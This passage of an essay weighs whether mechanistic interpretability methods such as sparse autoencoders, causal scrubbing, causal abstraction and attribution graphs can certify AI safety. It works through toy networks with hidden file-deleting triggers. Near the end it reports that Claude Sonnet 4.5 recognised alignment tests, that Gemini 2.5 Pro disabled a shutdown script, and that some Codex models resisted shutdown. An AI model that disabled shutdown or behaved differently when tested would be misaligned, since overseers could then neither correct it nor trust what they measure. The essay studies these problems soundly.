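Existing methods meet some of these criteria better than others. Sparse autoencoders do well on falsifiability, but their explanations are too easy to vary. Dictionary entries with little effect on the model act as free parameters, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits give testable causal accounts, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are the most promising, because these proofs turn an explanation into a guaranteed bound and show how much computation it takes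 to check. No one knows how to get useful bounds this way for much larger models.

One worry is that parts of the field could drift from explanation into description. A researcher who catalogues a model's features may be like a biologist who names the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. For certification, though, the catalogue's main weakness is probably that nobody can tell whether it is complete.

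### Five ways to evaluate an explanation

Barez and colleagues similarly complain that interpretability papers often report selected examples and omit failures or simple baselines. In their survey, they propose measuring a method on five dimensions and recommend reporting all five.

| Dimension | Question | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the parts' real effects? | Average gap between a part's score and its measured effect on the output |
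| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of lost performance that a reconstruction recovers |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance that remains when only those parts keep their original activations |
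| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | Accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it |

For completeness, researchers can replace some activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and calculate

loss recovery = (reconstructed loss − ablated loss) / (original loss − ablated loss)

If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with the activations ablated and 2.4 with the reconstruction in their place, the fraction of loss recovered is (2.4 − 6.0)/(2.0 − 6.0) = 0.9.

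Barez and colleagues say that thresholds like 0.9 may have no theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration. They also warn that other formulas could be just as reasonable, that scores can depend on the task, and that measuring everything is expensive, especially when it involves human studies. They present the framework as a starting point for standardisation.

The missing threshold can come from a safety claim, but it may be far stricter than these scores suggest. Most of the measures average over inputs, so they hardly change when the explanation is wrong about one input in a million. The circuit that counts the last ten bits in the toy network would therefore score almost perfectly despite missing the trigger.

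### What certification adds and what it can drop

Certification requires a quantified claim, such as "at most one deletion in a million runs", because the claim determines how accurate the explanation has to be. It also requires a bound or estimate for whatever remains unexplained, which a high completeness score can't replace.

For example, suppose researchers split an agent's score for deleting a file into a part they can explain and a remainder r. The agent deletes the file only if the total is above 0. They show that the explained part never rises above −1 when the file is a log, so deleting a log requires r to exceed 1. The total score has a variance of 4 on logs, and the explanation covers 99% of it, which leaves a mean squared remainder of 0.04. Then

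P(r > 1) ≤ P(r² ≥ 1) ≤ mean of r² = 0.04

Explaining 99% of the variance therefore guarantees only that the agent deletes at most one log in 25. To guarantee at most one in a million this way, the researchers would have to explain 99.999975% of the variance. Both guarantees require the true mean of r², which a sample could underestimate by missing the rare inputs on which r is huge.

Now suppose another team explains only 80% of the variance but proves from the weights that r is never above 0.9. This agent never deletes a log. The second explanation is worse by most of the standards above, and it is the one that certifies the safety property. (A later proposal, surprise accounting, takes another approach and scores an explanation by how much coincidence it leaves over.)

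The third addition is *validity beyond the inputs examined*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's fruitfulness criterion partly addresses this, since explanations score higher on it when they make predictions about new data. But checking those predictions on a sample has the same statistical limits as testing. A certificate has to cover every input in the stated set, or the whole distribution.

Several of the usual criteria matter less:

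- *Minimality*, the requirement that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts, can go. Extra parts may make an argument longer or a bound looser, but they don't make it false.
- *Unification and general laws* can go too, although they might make the next certificate cheaper.
- *Stability* matters mainly as a warning sign when the evidence is experimental. If two analyses produce different explanations and each leads to a valid proof about the same weights, the developer can use either one.
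- A *how-actually* account is unnecessary for *never* and *rate* claims if a cruder argument rules out the bad behaviour. *Mechanism* claims do need one, and *no-trigger* claims need an account of anything that could serve as a trigger.

Faithfulness is still required, but in a weaker form. The explanation has to be right about the quantities the argument uses, or wrong only in the safe direction. In their *Mathematical Philosophy* paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at some scale of precision, and they suggest that guarantees may need higher precision than monitoring does. This is probably true of many guarantees. But the remainder example suggests that the safety claim also determines where precision is needed, and that an explanation can be very rough everywhere else.

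### Whether a person has to understand it

Kästner and Crook think that one purpose of explanation is human understanding. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to properly understand their capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and be able to intervene. Kästner and Crook also argue that the public's trust in a technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply. Human understanding also has a practical benefit, since a person who can follow an explanation might notice that the safety property itself is wrong, for instance if it forbids deleting logs but allows overwriting them. A program that checks proofs would still accept a valid proof of that property.

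A machine can check an argument that no person could read. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) points out that an explanation can reveal how a system works without making it easier to understand, because what networks learn often diverges from intuitive concepts. Readable explanations can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers often show how understandable their results are but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

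The disagreement depends partly on whether people could understand these systems at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *alien concepts* as concepts that a model relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. They say interpretability may be fundamentally flawed if such concepts are common and important. They call the opposite conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence, and its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. They offer no argument for either form. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect structure that people fundamentally can't grasp, since scientists routinely invent new concepts when they lack the right ones.

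If certification required a person to read the whole explanation, the weak form would not be enough, because the failure might be in the part that nobody understands. A machine-checked proof could avoid this, since it can bound a component's effect even if nobody can interpret that component. People would still have to understand the safety property and have good reason to trust the checker. If an argument depends on judgement rather than proof, someone also has to follow it well enough to find any weak step, and it is unclear whether anyone could do that for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

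## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

A person or machine judging an explanation needs a way to find out if it is wrong. Interpretability researchers mostly test explanations by intervening on the network. For example, if the agent spares a file because a particular feature marks it as a log, switching that feature off should make the agent less likely to spare it. The results can depend heavily on how the researcher changes the network.

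### Faithfulness scores

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, correctly continues with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of attention heads that does this. Roughly, it detects the repeated name, passes on a signal not to attend to it, and copies the other name to the output.

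Researchers can test whether such a circuit is *sufficient* by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still prefers "Anna". They can test whether it is *necessary* by ablating the circuit itself and checking whether the preference disappears. A developer who believes that one circuit is the agent's only route to deleting files would care most about necessity, because if the agent can still delete files after the ablation, it must have another route. But a behaviour can survive the loss of the circuit that usually produces it, because parts that normally do little sometimes take over when others fail, much as half of the mouse's brain could restore activity in the other half.

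Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examine the score that Wang's team used for sufficiency. It compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and

faithfulness = (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated / logit difference of the full model) × 100%

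If the full model's output is 3.5 higher for "Anna" than for "Tom", and the output of the circuit alone is 2.8 higher, the score is 80%. A negative score means that the circuit's output is higher for "Tom". A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors "Anna" by more than the full model's does, which is also a mismatch.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Ablating a part means replacing its activation, and the researcher has to choose what to replace it with. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the part's average activation over some set of prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its activation on another prompt.

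Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3, of which the circuit contributes 2 and a head outside the circuit contributes 1 on every prompt. With zero ablation, the head's contribution is removed, so the circuit scores 2/3, or 67%. With mean ablation, the head still contributes 1, so the circuit scores 100%. Both scores are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone, while mean ablation tests whether it accounts for what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation for someone who takes that as given.

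This matters for safety arguments because a network's safety can depend on a constant. The bias of −8 prevents the second toy network from ever deleting a file. Mean ablation would preserve an equivalent constant no matter which component produced it, so a circuit could score 100% without including the reason the network is safe.

Miller and colleagues list six choices of this kind and found that seven earlier papers each used a different combination. Wang's team had reported a score of 87%, using mean ablation on whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead, the median score rose well above 100%. This is awkward because the circuit is a claim about connections, so this version of the test arguably fits it best. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered scores.

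The score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. Wang's team averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged last. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They encourage researchers to look at the worst case as well.

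The correct circuit can depend on the ablation used to define it. Miller and colleagues found this in tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but can be left out under resample ablation, which preserves it. Three automated methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same ablation that the methods used. A faithfulness score therefore doesn't mean much unless it is reported with the ablation and prompts used to compute it.

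### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit has the right parts, but not whether each part does what the researcher thinks it does. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a method that tests both. It replaces the network's activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

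Suppose a network reads three numbers and answers "true" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, a later part combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, replacing A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should not change the answer, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. Replacing C's activation with its activation on any input should not change the answer either.

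The algorithm makes such replacements throughout the network:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. Look at each part that feeds into the current one. If the hypothesis gives that part a role, pick a random input on which the feature it supposedly represents has the same value as on the current input. Compute the part's activation for that new input by repeating this step on everything that feeds into it.
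3. If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, use its activation on a random input. (All irrelevant parts feeding into the same place share one random input.)
4. Calculate the output from these mixed activations and score it against the correct answer for the reference input.
5. Repeat many times and compare the average score with the network's normal one.

Redwood Research prefers resampling a part's values over replacing them with zeros or means, because resampling keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input.

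The team first tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They thought that two heads checked whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checked that the nesting depth never falls below zero. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. Specifying in detail how the pair of heads worked gave 88%, specifying the third head gave 84%, and specifying both gave 72%. Scores tend to fall as hypotheses get more specific, because more specific hypotheses permit more replacements. The full version mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

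They also tested the standard example of a circuit, a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, in a two-layer model without MLPs. The usual explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. They raised this to 86% by letting the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and by letting more information through from the first layer. Some of the behaviour remained unexplained even in such a small model, but the result is good evidence that the test can expose gaps in a popular explanation.

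A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If every log in the dataset has a name ending in ".log", the test can't distinguish a part of the network that recognises logs from one that recognises the name. Errors can also cancel out. Some networks have circuits that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply, and a hypothesis that ignores these circuits can overestimate how much the rule contributes. The team suggest letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this would change the score most. This might expose cancelling errors, but it wouldn't help with the log example, because the dataset would still have no logs with other names.

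One of the team later wrote in the comments that the main contribution was negative results, which led them to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. The same team member doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the tests had worked fairly well on toy models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up. Success on practical tasks doesn't measure how wrong the underlying explanation might be, which a certificate has to bound, though such tasks are probably a sensible way to judge a monitoring tool.

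### Causal abstraction

A more general theory of what these tests measure comes from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the network and the proposed explanation as two causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for calculating each one from the others. The explanation is the simpler model, and might be an algorithm with three or four variables. Let τ be a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

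τ(network after I) = algorithm after ω(I)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and making it on the algorithm.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base input and 9 on the source. Replacing 3 with 9 while keeping c = 3 gives a predicted output of 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the source, copies the activations that supposedly hold S, and pastes them into a run on the base input. The result also tells the researcher something about rival hypotheses:

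| What the copied activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| Only a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The whole sum | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If every swap used the same input as both base and source, this proportion would measure only how often the network and the algorithm agree in ordinary use. Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, using a distribution over interventions, a measure of how far apart the results are, and a statistic to summarise those distances. The statistic is usually the mean, which suits a *rate* claim, but they note that earlier work used the maximum, which is closer to what a *never* claim requires.

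Researchers still have to choose which activations to test for S. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that they can miss real structure if they test the wrong ones. Distributed alignment search instead uses training to find a direction that makes the swaps succeed, but those swaps can succeed for the wrong reason.

### Successful swaps that mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and

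output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. Patching along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third neuron still holds 1, even though the new output makes it look as though the patch replaced the network's copy of the input. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron and used it to activate the second, which is normally silent. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and the silent neuron *dormant*.

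They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They searched for a direction that the model uses to identify which of the two names came first, and patched its value from one prompt into another with the names in the opposite order. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Eighth-layer MLP | Residual stream after that layer |
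|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, so the search can also find real structure. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they still found a direction there, and its effect was stronger.

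Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check is faulty. Everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the input in the toy network, but the direction for that neuron also has a disconnected part. Removing that part cuts the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject the right answer too. They also note that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer on only 4.2% of swaps, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single part can matter without flipping the answer, because several parts usually contribute to it.

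More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues think "illusion" is the wrong word for what are simply facts about how networks represent things. Their example shows that the check can't be applied automatically. But a claim about *mechanism* requires inferring what the network normally does from a successful swap, and their example doesn't restore that inference.

A dormant pathway could be more than an artefact to someone worried about rare failures. In the first toy network, the neuron that detects the 20-bit trigger is dormant. It is almost always 0, but setting it to 1 deletes the file. Such a pathway matters if some input can activate it, and the swap doesn't show whether any input can.

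### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. This amounts to ablating the others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how accurate such simplifications remain on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep, and scored the models on predicting the right closing bracket.

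Friedman and colleagues simplified a model by keeping only four dimensions of the second layer's attention calculation. On familiar bracket patterns, this left nearly all predictions unchanged. On patterns absent from the training data, the original model still got almost everything right, but the simplified one often gave different answers. Another simplification, which made each position attend to only one earlier token, matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better. The researchers also found gaps between original and simplified models when they trained models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages.

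An explanation can therefore underestimate a network, which may keep the developer from getting a valid certificate, or overestimate it, which may lead to a false one. These errors are a serious problem for *shift* claims because an explanation can match the network on all the data used to check it and still be wrong on the inputs the claim is about.

### Several explanations for one network

Swapping activations may not pick out a single explanation, even with unlimited data. For example, a network might keep a, b and c in separate neurons and then add all three in one step. To test the hypothesis that it first computes a + b, we can patch along the direction that combines the first two neurons. With the same base and source as before, the neurons change from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as predicted. But patching along the direction that combines the last two neurons gives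 (1, 5, 6), which also adds up to 12, as predicted by the hypothesis that the network first computes b + c. The hypothesis that it first computes a + c passes too, and all three pass every possible swap, even though they contradict each other and the network doesn't add any pair first.

Statisticians call a question *non-identifiable* if several answers fit any possible data equally well. Wu and colleagues would probably say that the network contains all three algorithms, since no set of directions is privileged. The disagreement matters only for claims about the mechanism, because the three explanations predict the same outputs.

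The problem gets much worse if the translation τ can be any function. Suppose a layer's activations are different for every input in the test. The translation could then look up which input produced each activation and return the value the hypothesis assigns to that input. Some swaps would combine values that no single input produces. For each of these, the translation could pick an unused activation that makes the later layers give the predicted output. With enough unused activations, every swap would succeed for any hypothesis, because the translation would be performing the computation attributed to the network.

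One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as directions, but this assumes that the network represents the relevant features that way. Another is to test on inputs that weren't used in the search, which should catch a translation that has only memorised the answers. This helps but isn't enough, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction still had its effect when they tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

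### What a passed test supports

A good score shows that the explanation and the network agree on average over the inputs and interventions the researcher tried. This can be enough for a *mechanism* claim about similar inputs. For instance, a researcher could give some logs ordinary names, give some ordinary files names ending in ".log", and swap the supposed "audit log" feature between them. If the agent's treatment of a file follows the feature and not the name, the result is strong evidence against the rival explanation for files like these.

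These tests add little support to a *rate* claim. They sample the network's behaviour, so the 3/n bound applies to them as it does to ordinary testing. They can, however, show why a failure happens once someone has found one.

For a *never* claim, the researcher would have to try every swap. The toy network with the trigger has 2³⁰ possible inputs, so there are 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) pairs of base and source inputs. Anyone who could run that many swaps could run all the inputs directly and wouldn't need the explanation. To avoid trying every swap, the researcher would have to prove that the explanation is faithful over whole regions of inputs at once.

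The tests are also weak at finding triggers. If a hypothesis about that network leaves out the trigger neuron, causal scrubbing would change the average score by only about two in a million, because random inputs almost never activate the neuron. A researcher who thought to set the neuron to 1 would see the network delete the file. In a network this small, the researcher could then work out from the weights which inputs would have the same effect. In a large model, many directions might cause harm if someone forced them to unusual values, and the researcher would still have to find out which of them an input could push to those values.

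## Complete reverse engineering as a route to safety

If researchers had recovered a network's whole algorithm, they wouldn't have to guess which unusual internal values an input could produce, because they could work it out. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe this as the field's ambition: to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode (a program written in something close to ordinary language). The toy network with the 20-bit trigger needs only three lines:

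```
if the first twenty bits are all 1: delete the file
otherwise, if at least five of the last ten bits are 1: compress the file
otherwise: leave the file alone
```

These lines show that the network sometimes deletes files, and which inputs make it do so. The specification settles the *never* and *rate* claims immediately, as long as it matches the network exactly.

A specification of a large language model would be far too long to read. Proponents of complete reverse engineering hope to break the model into features and check those instead.

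### Enumerative safety

*Enumerative safety* is the proposal to examine every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from Anthropic, starts with claims such as "a model will never lie". Researchers can't test such a claim on every input, but they might be able to check every feature if they had a complete set. For example, a network with 1,000 features that are each either on or off has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible combinations, but a researcher would have only 1,000 features to check.

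Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The list contains every feature the network uses.
2. Each feature's label correctly states what it represents.
3. None of the features is dangerous.
4. A network without dangerous features cannot behave dangerously.
5. Therefore, the network is safe.

Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is doubtful that anyone could establish them for a real model.

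### Missing features

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features, but nothing guarantees that the list is complete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which Anthropic researchers trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million dictionary entries. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Also in 2024, OpenAI researchers measured the effect of such a gap by replacing some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

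The list of features is incomplete, because at least some of the unexplained part consists of unlisted features rather than noise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that larger autoencoders capture new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The team also sees no sign that the error will go away.

Rare features are especially likely to be missing from an autoencoder's dictionary. If a feature is active on one token in a billion and the autoencoder is trained on ten billion tokens, the feature is active about ten times, so giving it an entry barely reduces the training loss. If a feature responds only to a secret signal that never appears in the training text, the autoencoder has no examples of it, and a larger dictionary won't help.

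It is also unclear what a complete list of features would be. Barez and colleagues count feature splitting, where one feature becomes several in a larger dictionary, among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Another is that the dictionary changes when training starts from a different random seed. Sharkey and colleagues treat it as an open question whether sparsity is the right proxy for interpretability.

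### Wrong labels

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but this can go wrong even when the pattern looks obvious. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study of a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated the neuron most had a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when the researchers used a different dataset.

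A label can also be accurate as a prediction and wrong about the mechanism. Olah gives the example of an image classifier that detects dogs' heads. The layer before the head detector has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer can predict very accurately whether the image contains a dog's head, so a researcher might report a "dog head" feature there, even though the network doesn't compute one until the next layer.

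Enumerative safety leaves little room for mistakes like these. If 99.9% of the labels on a million features are right, 1,000 are wrong, and one of those could be on the feature that makes the agent delete logs. A stricter test would use the label to predict when the feature is active, replace the real values in the network with the predicted ones, and check that the network still performs as well. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes this kind of test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He says that every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero under the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

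### Harmful combinations of harmless features

The premise that no feature is dangerous is false for almost any useful model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features related to unsafe code, deception, power seeking and criminal information, but says their mere existence shouldn't change how dangerous we think models are. This seems right, because a model has to represent scams to warn people about them. The researchers also looked for the features that contributed to Sonnet's refusals of harmful requests, and a feature for dangerous content might well help a model refuse.

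The argument would be stronger if researchers checked what each feature does. They might try to show, for instance, that features for deception never influence the model's statements to its user about its own actions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits that such features belong to, and that the work hadn't shown any feature to be useful for safety.

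Harmless features can also combine to produce harm. The agent might have one feature for a nearly full disk, another for large files that nobody has opened recently, and a third for freeing space by deleting files. A reviewer would probably approve all three, but together they could make the agent delete an audit log. *Critiques of Interpretability*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, objects to enumerative safety on these grounds, arguing that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features.

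Checking combinations of features brings back the large numbers that listing the features was supposed to avoid. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. The features in most of these combinations never interact, and analysing the weights can rule out many of them, but that analysis still has to be done. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* questions whether analysing every circuit would be enough to detect deception. An agent can also write a plan to a file and read it back later, so even a complete account of how it produces one token would not fully explain its behaviour over a long task.

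### Organisation among features

Olah's main hope is that features form families whose members differ in a few variables, so that nobody would have to read millions of unrelated labels. For example, some language models seem to have neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. With 50,000 tokens and 100 languages, that could mean five million features, but someone who understood the pattern could describe them in one sentence. Olah compares this to a database, which people can understand from its structure without reading every entry.

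He also hopes that the same features recur across models, which would let researchers reuse their work. Many features in image classifiers recur, but superposition has made similar structure harder to find in language models. Exceptions within a family of features are a problem for safety. If someone trained a model to delete logs in response to one token in one language, the general description of the family would miss that behavior, so researchers would still need a way to check every member.

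A program could do that checking, and AI systems could write the explanations too. Olah thinks there is a significant chance that automation will be very important, but he worries about relying on AI to audit AI. The auditing model might be untrustworthy in the same way as the model it is auditing, and then the audit would fail when it was needed. He mentions a middle option in which people verify the important parts.

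### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how they interact. To study these interactions, Anthropic researchers train *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a more readable network called a *replacement model*. For one prompt, an *attribution graph* shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the output.

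In 2025, they applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic had released to customers. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas contributing to features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step and didn't simply recall the answer.

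The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt and includes error terms, which correct the transcoders' mistakes so that the calculation matches the original model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement model without those corrections predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to one word and not another.

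Attribution graphs can therefore support claims about the mechanism a model uses on particular prompts, especially when an intervention confirms them. But they can't establish that a model will never behave in a certain way, because the error terms differ from one prompt to the next and could contain anything. Explaining a quarter of the prompts also doesn't amount to explaining a quarter of the algorithm, since nobody knows how much of the model's computation the other prompts involve.

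### Networks built to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to reverse engineer. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers, including Gao, described weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron that would normally take input from 4,000 others might then take input from about four, so a researcher can trace its inputs by hand.

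One of their tasks was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. On tasks like this one, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance.

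Gao compares this with the 2022 circuit for completing sentences about Anna and Tom. That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and doesn't cover the MLPs. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, not just over prompts for that task. Gao concedes that this test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that randomly chosen neurons in the model are much harder to interpret than the ones in these circuits.

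The comparison is a little unfair because one team explained an existing model while the other built its own. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models, for example by training a sparse model to match one on a narrow range of inputs. The computation required is a bigger obstacle, since a network that can't use superposition needs to be much larger to perform as well. DeepMind's team sees no sign that readable networks will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Gao replies that they don't have to, because a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, could teach researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2.

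**Parameter decomposition** also works on the weights, but it starts from a network that someone has already trained. It writes the weights as a sum of components,

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

and looks for components such that only a few are needed for any one input. The components add up to the original weights, so this avoids the missing part that a dictionary of activations leaves. But researchers still have to work out what each component does and show that it is irrelevant on the inputs where they leave it out. Most of the early demonstrations were on toy models. Gao considers the approach promising.

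Complete explanations remain rare even for very small networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, released a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. Later that year, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to address the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

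In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed by its own progress and by other people's. It cited the persistent error in learned features, self-repair (where other parts of a network take over after an ablation), and the added complexity of models using tools over many steps.

The team now starts with a safety goal and looks for a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

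Their main example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it was recognising the tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

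The 0% figure could easily have been mistaken for proof of safety, and a very partial understanding of the model was enough to expose the error. The 8% figure doesn't certify safety either. The team notes that the subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so removing it may have caused some of the bad behaviour. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check.

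In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after being given the same clarification. Confusion apparently explained Gemini's behaviour in the cases tested, but not the behaviour of every model.

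The team had mixed results with sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built on interpretable features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as features that distinguish people the model has learned facts about from people it hasn't. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team learned little in early 2024, when it mainly tried to improve reconstruction scores, and much more once it asked what the method could do.

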